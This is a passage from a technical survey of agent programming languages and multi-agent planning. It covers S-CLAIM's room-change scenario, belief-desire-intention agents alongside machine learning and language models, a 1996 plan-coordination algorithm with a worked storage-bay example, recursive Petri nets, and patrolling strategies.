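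S-CLAIM has an instruction for removing knowledge, which the published rules for CLAIM lacked. Benea's list of its operations includes `in`, `out`, `open` and `acid`, but neither `move` nor any of the permissions that let a CLAIM agent refuse a visitor. Benea left security to future work. That is a serious gap in a system whose agents travel to people's phones, because keeping out unknown agents may matter more on a phone than in an image archive.

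### A course changes rooms

The designers tested S-CLAIM on a scenario set in a university. A student called Alice is due at a computer science course, and the room changes. A Course agent, which represents the course, deals with the change through a reactive behaviour. In slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

```
(reactive changeRoom
  (receive scheduling ?course ?room)
  (addK (scheduling ?course ?room))
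  (if (readK (roomAgent ?room ?host))
   then
     (forAllK (userAgent ?student ?contact)
       (send ?contact (scheduling ?course ?host)))
     (in ?host)
   else
     (send ?parent (whoManagesRoom this ?room))))
```

Suppose the course is moving to room 204.

1. A `scheduling` message arrives with the name of the course and the number 204, and triggers the behaviour.
2. `addK` adds the new room to the agent's knowledge.
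3. `readK` looks up which agent manages room 204. Suppose it finds `room204Agent`.
4. `forAllK` goes through all the students' agents that the Course agent knows and sends each one the name of the new room's agent. Alice's agent can now tell her where to go.
5. With `in`, the Course agent enters `room204Agent`. The tree of agents now matches the building, with the course inside its room.

If step 3 finds nothing, the Course agent asks its parent to identify the room's manager, and the behaviour ends before any student hears about the change. Another behaviour has to receive the parent's answer and then carry out steps 4 and 5.

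Step 2 can also cause trouble because it adds the new room without removing the old one. Unless another behaviour deletes the old entry, the agent has two rooms on record for one course, and a later lookup could return the wrong one.

Once a minute, a cyclic behaviour in the Course agent compares the number of students in the room with a minimum. If enough have come, the agent calls an outside function to work out a percentage and sends the result to the professor's agent to signal that the course can begin. The professor then decides whether to start. As is typical in S-CLAIM, the agent program controls when to calculate and where to send the result, while the function does the arithmetic. At the end of the course, a Feedback agent moves to the students' handheld devices to collect their opinions of it.

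The group demonstrated S-CLAIM agents in the Smart Room of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. AmIciTy describes the demonstration as successful and says the agents worked with web services that supplied the users' locations. The scenario gives the tree a clearer purpose than CLAIM's village game did, because nesting now represents where people and events are. But the scenario is still weak evidence for mobile agents, because an ordinary scheduling service could have told Alice about the room and a message could have asked for her feedback.

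The demonstration also did not show that the redesign had fixed CLAIM's faults. Benea reported no figures for memory or speed and no trial in which programmers learned both languages, and listed rigorous testing of the platform's reliability as future work. Moving an agent from a PC to a phone did show directly that Android support was possible.

In *tATAmI*, Olaru, Benea and colleagues (2015) presented a fuller platform for S-CLAIM agents. The same year, Benea, Adina Magda Florea and El Fallah Seghrouchni described *CAmI*, a new language for combining separate ambient applications into larger environments. One tATAmI application, a student project at the Politehnica in Bucharest, makes better use of mobility. Students in a debate entered opinions on their phones, and when they changed groups, their opinions moved with them.

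### Agent languages after machine learning

As these languages developed, machine learning changed what people expected of intelligent software. Some researchers argued that developers would soon train such systems instead of programming them. Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era*, replied that learning alone was not enough and that agent languages based on beliefs, desires and intentions were an ideal framework for combining it with other techniques. Their three-page paper summarises a longer journal article from 2020. Jason, from the first volume, and GOAL, from the second, were still in use in 2021.

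They describe two ways to combine the approaches. In the first, "AI as a service", the learned component stays outside the agent. The engineer's search agent might send each picture to an image-recognition service and store the answer as a belief, such as `shows(picture17, bridge)`. This works with existing languages, and the programmer still decides when to call the service and what to do with the result. But it suits components that have finished training better than ones that learn while the agent works.

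In the second, the learned component becomes part of the agent's decision-making. The search agent might learn from experience which archive to query first. Bordini and colleagues suggest fixing some parts of an agent's behaviour and letting others adapt. A developer could write exact plans for goals covered by safety rules or regulations, and leave the agent to learn or work out how to reach the rest.

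Their case rests largely on the claim that people can understand and verify agent programs more easily than learned ones. This is plausible when the plans are written by hand, because the program's beliefs and goals give a reason for each action. The advantage shrinks as learning takes over more of the choices. If a trained component picks the archive, the program's record shows which one it picked but may not explain why. Bordini and colleagues recognise part of this problem and list how to specify and certify such mixed agents as an open question.

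Large language models, which generate text and can call other programs, have since become the usual basis for new software agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares these agents with classic multi-agent systems. It concludes that language models do not have beliefs or desires in the human sense, but that the older belief-desire-intention model is still a useful way to structure what they do. Its example is ChatBDI, which it describes as combining Jason with a language model that updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) instead describes the language model in ChatBDI as an interface between people and the agents. The difference matters for verification because Jason's rules still determine what the agent does if the language model only translates, but not if it selects intentions.

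*astra-langchain4j* itself follows the service approach, letting programs written in the agent language ASTRA call language models. Its researchers found little earlier work of this kind, and the closest they knew of was a proposal, not yet implemented, to extend the JadexV platform.

Most developers now use toolkits that owe little to this tradition. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares Shoham's agent-oriented programming and 2APL, a successor to 3APL, with products such as OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. These toolkits provide much of what the 2005 questions about platforms covered, including tools for tracing an agent's actions and ways for agents to hand work to one another. Unlike them, 2APL has a syntax and an operational semantics for beliefs, goals and plans. The paper raises the question of how programmers could make the boundaries of responsibility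 in today's toolkits equally explicit.

S-CLAIM's designers drew such a boundary when they moved algorithms out of the language. Its rules can determine when the Course agent calls a function and who receives the result, but not whether the result is right. Replacing the function with a language model keeps that boundary but makes the result much harder to predict.

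## Coordinating the plans of several agents

*A Coordination Algorithm for Multi-Agent Planning* (El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad, 1996) gives a procedure for fitting a new agent's plan to plans that are already coordinated and under way. The agents at work carry on without changing their plans, and the newcomer waits only where its actions would conflict with theirs. At a port, for example, an arriving agent would not have to stop the others to work out a joint plan, or wait until they have finished.

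Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and postconditions, which hold once it has run. An action in one agent's plan can interact with an action in another's in five ways:

- Redundant actions have the same results, so one agent can act for both.
- A helpful action brings about a precondition of the other action.
- A harmful action destroys a precondition of the other, so the order of the two matters.
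- Exclusive actions each use up something of which there is only enough for one.
- Incompatible actions have contradictory results, so they cannot run at the same moment.

The 1996 algorithm puts actions in a safe order and leaves out redundant ones. Ordering cannot help with exclusive actions, because the first agent to act uses up what the second needs.

### When a plan is feasible

A plan is a partially ordered set of actions: some must come before others, and the agent may choose the order of the rest. It is feasible if every action can run whichever permitted order the agent chooses. For each precondition *p* of an action *a*, this requires two things:

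- An earlier action *b* in the plan brings about *p*.
- Any action that makes *p* false comes before *b* or after *a*, or is *b* or *a* itself.

Under this strict definition, the first action in a plan cannot have a precondition, because no earlier action can supply it. A plan's own actions therefore have to create every condition it relies on, even one that already holds.

The algorithm also depends on which results an agent must protect. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad call a postcondition necessary if a later action in the same plan requires it and no action in between produces it again.

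### Fitting in the newcomer

1. The newcomer sends its plan to every agent already at work.
2. Each of these agents first makes the newcomer wait for the end of its own plan. It does this by requiring each of its last actions to come before each of the newcomer's first actions.
3. It then takes one constraint, which puts its own action *a* before the newcomer's action *b*, and checks for a conflict. The two conflict if *a* destroys a necessary postcondition of *b*, or if *b* destroys a precondition of *a*.
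4. If they don't conflict, it replaces the constraint with weaker ones: the actions just before *a* must precede *b*, and *a* must precede the actions just after *b*. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until only conflicting pairs remain.
5. It sends the remaining constraints to the newcomer, which starts work. Whenever an earlier agent finishes an action named in a constraint, it tells the newcomer, which runs *b* only after receiving every message that *b* depends on.

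In symbols, an agent can relax a constraint if both of these hold, where `¬Post(a)` contains the negation of each postcondition of *a*:

```
¬Post(a) ∩ PostNec(b) = ∅
Pre(a) ∩ ¬Post(b) = ∅
```

The newcomer also skips an action if the other agents have already brought about all its necessary postconditions.

This procedure compares pairs of actions instead of listing the ways two whole plans could overlap. Two sequences of ten actions have 100 pairs but 184,756 possible interleavings. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad contrast their method with two earlier ones. Von Martial's could coordinate only two agents at a time, while Alami's handled many but suspended the existing agents during coordination.

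### Two agents and one storage bay

In this constructed example, agent A is already working when agent B arrives. They share one storage bay, which is either free or occupied.

| Action | Preconditions | Postconditions | Necessary postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: make sure the bay is free | None | Bay free | Bay free |
| A2: unload a container into the bay | Bay free | Bay occupied | Bay occupied |
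| A3: move that container to a train | Bay occupied | Bay free | None |
| B1: fetch a container by lorry | None | Lorry loaded | Lorry loaded |
| B2: make sure the bay is free | None | Bay free | Bay free |
| B3: put B's container in the bay | Lorry loaded, bay free | Lorry empty, bay occupied | None |

A performs its actions in the order shown. B can do B1 and B2 in either order, but both must come before B3. Agent A begins by requiring A3 to precede both B1 and B2, then relaxes what it can:

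| Constraint | Conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A3 before B1 | No | Becomes A2 before B1 and A3 before B3 |
| A2 before B1 | No | Becomes A1 before B1 and A2 before B3 |
| A1 before B1 | No | Becomes A1 before B3 |
| A3 before B2 | Yes, B2 would clear away the container that A3 needs | Stays |
| A3 before B3 | No | Becomes A2 before B3 |
| A2 before B3 | Yes, B3 would fill the bay that A2 needs free | Stays |
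| A1 before B3 | No | Disappears |

Only the requirement that A3 come before B2 matters, since it implies that A2 comes before B3. B can fetch its container at once. If A needs another 40 minutes and fetching takes 30, B can store its container after about 40 minutes, instead of the 70 it would take if B waited for A before fetching.

The combined plan has four preconditions to check:

- A2 needs a free bay, which A1 supplies. B3 would fill the bay, but it comes after A2.
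- A3 needs an occupied bay, which A2 supplies. A1 frees the bay before A2, and B2 does so only after A3.
- B3 needs a loaded lorry, which B1 supplies, and no other action empties the lorry.
- B3 needs a free bay, which B2 supplies. A2 fills the bay before B2, and nothing fills it between B2 and B3.

B also saves an action. By the time it hears that A3 has finished, the bay is free, so it skips B2.

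Taken literally, however, the same rule would also make B skip B3. No action follows B3, so it has no necessary postconditions, and the requirement that the others bring them about is trivially met. B would then never store its container. For the same reason, the conflict test does not stop an earlier agent from undoing a newcomer's final result. A standard remedy in planning is to end each plan with an artificial action whose preconditions are the plan's goals, which makes those results necessary.

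### Why the combined plan works

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad prove that all the plans, together with the remaining constraints, form a feasible plan. Their proof adds the agents one at a time. The first agent's plan is feasible by itself. Step 2 puts all of each new agent's actions after those of the earlier agents, so the new agent cannot destroy anything they still need. The earlier agents also cannot destroy anything the new agent creates and relies on, because they finish before it is created.

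Each replacement in step 4 frees one pair of actions, *a* and *b*, from their order. Every other pair keeps its order, because the weaker constraints connect *b* to what comes before *a*, and *a* to what comes after *b*. Freeing the pair could do harm only if *a* destroyed something that *b* supplies to a later action, or if *b* destroyed something that *a* needs, and step 3 has ruled out both.

The proof doesn't cover skipped actions. Another agent may have brought about an action's result and then destroyed it, so before skipping an action, the newcomer should wait for the messages about it and check that the result still holds. That would be safe, because by then the earlier agents have finished every action that could destroy the result. The proof also assumes that newcomers join one at a time, so if two arrive together, one has to go first.

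### When an agent fails

El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad say their algorithm allows for agent failures because agents take the constraints into account gradually as the plans run. This is partly right, since earlier agents never wait for a newcomer and can therefore continue if its program crashes. Agents also cannot wait for one another in a circle, because each waits only for agents that arrived before it.

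But if A breaks down after A2, the message about A3 never arrives, and B waits forever with a loaded lorry because the algorithm sets no time limit. Cancelling A's constraints automatically would not be safe, because B would then run B2 and clear away A's container. B would first have to find out what state A had left the bay in. El Fallah Seghrouchni's later work with Potiron and Taillibert includes a 2009 paper that LIP6 lists as *Autonomous Agents: When the Mailbox Remains Empty*.

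### Plans that open other plans

The 1996 paper ends by suggesting plans with several levels of detail. A shipping agent could then treat "find a carrier" as one action and work out how to do it only when it reaches that step. In a second paper that year, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad represented such plans with recursive Petri nets.

An ordinary Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens. For example, `load` might take one token from `containerWaiting` and one from `craneFree`, and put one in `containerLoaded`. If `craneFree` holds only one token, two agents cannot both take it. The state of the net, called its marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

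In a recursive Petri net, the state is a tree. Each node of the tree is a thread with its own marking. Finkel, Haddad and Khmelnitsky (2021), in *Coverability, Termination, and Finiteness in Recursive Petri Nets*, define three kinds of transition:

- An elementary transition changes the thread's own tokens, as in an ordinary net.
- An abstract transition removes its input tokens and opens a child thread with a starting marking. Its output tokens do not appear yet.
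- A cut transition closes its thread and every thread below it. The parent then receives the output tokens of the abstract transition that opened the closed thread.

A constructed shipping example uses all three:

1. The top thread has a token in `order`. The abstract transition `findCarrier` removes it and opens a child thread.
2. The child opens two threads of its own, one to negotiate with a ferry company and one with a railway.
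3. The ferry company offers space. The ferry thread cuts itself, and the child receives a token in `offer`.
4. The child can now cut itself too. It disappears along with the unfinished railway negotiation, and the top thread receives a token in `booked`.
5. The elementary transition `load` uses that token, and the shipment continues.

In *Modelling and Analyzing Systems with Recursive Petri Nets* (2000), Haddad and Poitrenaud call this removal of whole branches indispensable for modelling plans in multi-agent systems. It lets the agent abandon the railway negotiation at any stage without a separate rule for each stage. But it removes the negotiation only from the model, so a real agent would still have to tell the railway that it was withdrawing.

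Haddad and Poitrenaud later reported that algorithms can decide whether one of these nets can reach a given state and whether its number of reachable states is finite. Finkel and colleagues then showed that four problems about the nets are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The four include termination, which asks whether a plan must always end, and coverability, which asks whether the net can reach a state that contains at least certain threads and tokens.

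The corresponding problems for ordinary Petri nets are equally hard, although recursive nets can describe more systems. Adding sub-plans therefore doesn't put these problems in a harder class, but checking a large plan may still be impractical. Linear temporal logic can express requirements such as "every order eventually leads to a delivery or a cancellation". Finkel and colleagues note that no general algorithm can check formulas in this logic for recursive nets, though one exists for a restricted, sequential kind.

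### Plans with fuel and deadlines

These nets cannot represent time explicitly, which matters when an aircraft must intercept an intruder before a deadline and still have enough fuel to return. In the 2005 workshop volume by Bordini and colleagues, Frédéric Marc, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Irène Degirmenciyan-Cartault describe a method they developed for SCALA, a Dassault Aviation project on simulating missions. They model each aircraft's plan as a hybrid automaton, which combines states with quantities that change at different rates, such as time and fuel. In their example, four aircraft patrol an area and two leave to intercept a threat. If the threat leaves the area before the two get close enough, they return to base.

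An aircraft with two possible courses can delay choosing between them. It calculates how much fuel each would need and keeps both open while it has more than the larger amount. For instance, if one course needs 300 kilograms and the other 400, then once its fuel falls below 400, the aircraft drops the second course and keeps the first.

The agents also have to check which of their courses fit together. Each goes through its course until it reaches a task that depends on another agent, then lets another agent continue. If all of them are waiting, or if a task misses its deadline, they reject the combination. In an example with three agents and two courses each, they rejected four of the eight combinations. The method may not scale well, because ten agents with two courses each would have 1,024 combinations to consider. The three researchers gave no timings for larger groups.

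### Giving way to an urgent plan

In the 1996 algorithm the newcomer always gives way, which is wrong if its plan is urgent. Muhammad Adnan Hashmi and El Fallah Seghrouchni reversed this in *Merging of Temporal Plans supported by Plan Repairing* (2010), which coordinates a high-priority plan, made in reaction to an event, with a plan for a goal the agent was already pursuing. Both are temporal plans, meaning that their actions take time.

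Their algorithm first tries to merge the two plans unchanged. This fails if the urgent plan includes an exclusive action, which takes a resource and never releases it, and the other plan needs that resource. For example, an urgent container might stay in the only storage bay indefinitely. The algorithm then repairs the less urgent plan with an extended version of the planner Sapa, which looks for a way to reach the goal despite the urgent plan. The other container could perhaps go straight onto a lorry. Hashmi and El Fallah Seghrouchni describe the repair method as sound, so any repaired plan it returns should work, but soundness does not guarantee that it will find one. In their 2012 chapter *Multi-Agent Planning*, they apply merging and repair to two separate agents, one of which must change its plan because the other's is more important. The number of possible states still grows exponentially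 when agents can act at the same time, a difficulty that *MA-LAMA*, a more recent planner for several agents, addresses.

### Patrolling without exchanging plans

El Fallah Seghrouchni and her colleagues studied how agents patrolling a set of places could divide the work while relying less on a central coordinator and on the constant communication it would require.

The usual measure is idleness, the time since any agent last visited a place. Its average over all places and times shows how well the agents cover the area, and its highest value is the longest that any place went unvisited. *LSTM Path-Maker* (Othmani-Guibourg, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Farges, 2022) explains two reference strategies. In the reactive strategy, each agent goes to the neighbouring place it has gone longest without visiting. It doesn't know about the others' visits, so it may go to a place that another agent has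 just left. In the centralised strategy, a coordinator knows every visit and chooses each agent's destination by weighing idleness against travel time.

In *Idleness Estimation for Distributed Multiagent Patrolling* (2023), Othmani-Guibourg, Farges and El Fallah-Seghrouchni used records of the centralised strategy to train agents to estimate idleness from their own visits. Agents with similar estimates tend to choose the same destination, so each agent drew a random value around its estimate. In a second version, agents within communication range also exchanged information about recent visits.

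They tested the strategies on three maps with 5, 10, 15 and 25 agents. Each simulation lasted 3,000 steps, and the plotted results are averages over 100 runs. Without communication, the random estimators beat the reactive strategy in 67% of scenarios and beat the researchers' earlier strategy, in which a recurrent neural network picks the next place, in 62%. The version with communication did best among the strategies without a coordinator, provided that agents gave idleness a weight of 0.2 and travel time a weight of 0.8. Equal weights did worse, probably because the idleness estimates were unreliable.

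The neural networks did little to improve the patrols. Othmani-Guibourg and colleagues compared three estimators: a neural network, a linear formula and a plain average from the training data. The average gave the best patrols in 52 of 96 cases, the linear formula in 30 and the neural network in 14, even though the average had made the largest errors in tests on recorded data. More accurate estimates therefore did not lead to better patrols, and the researchers suggest training future estimators directly on how well the agents patrol.
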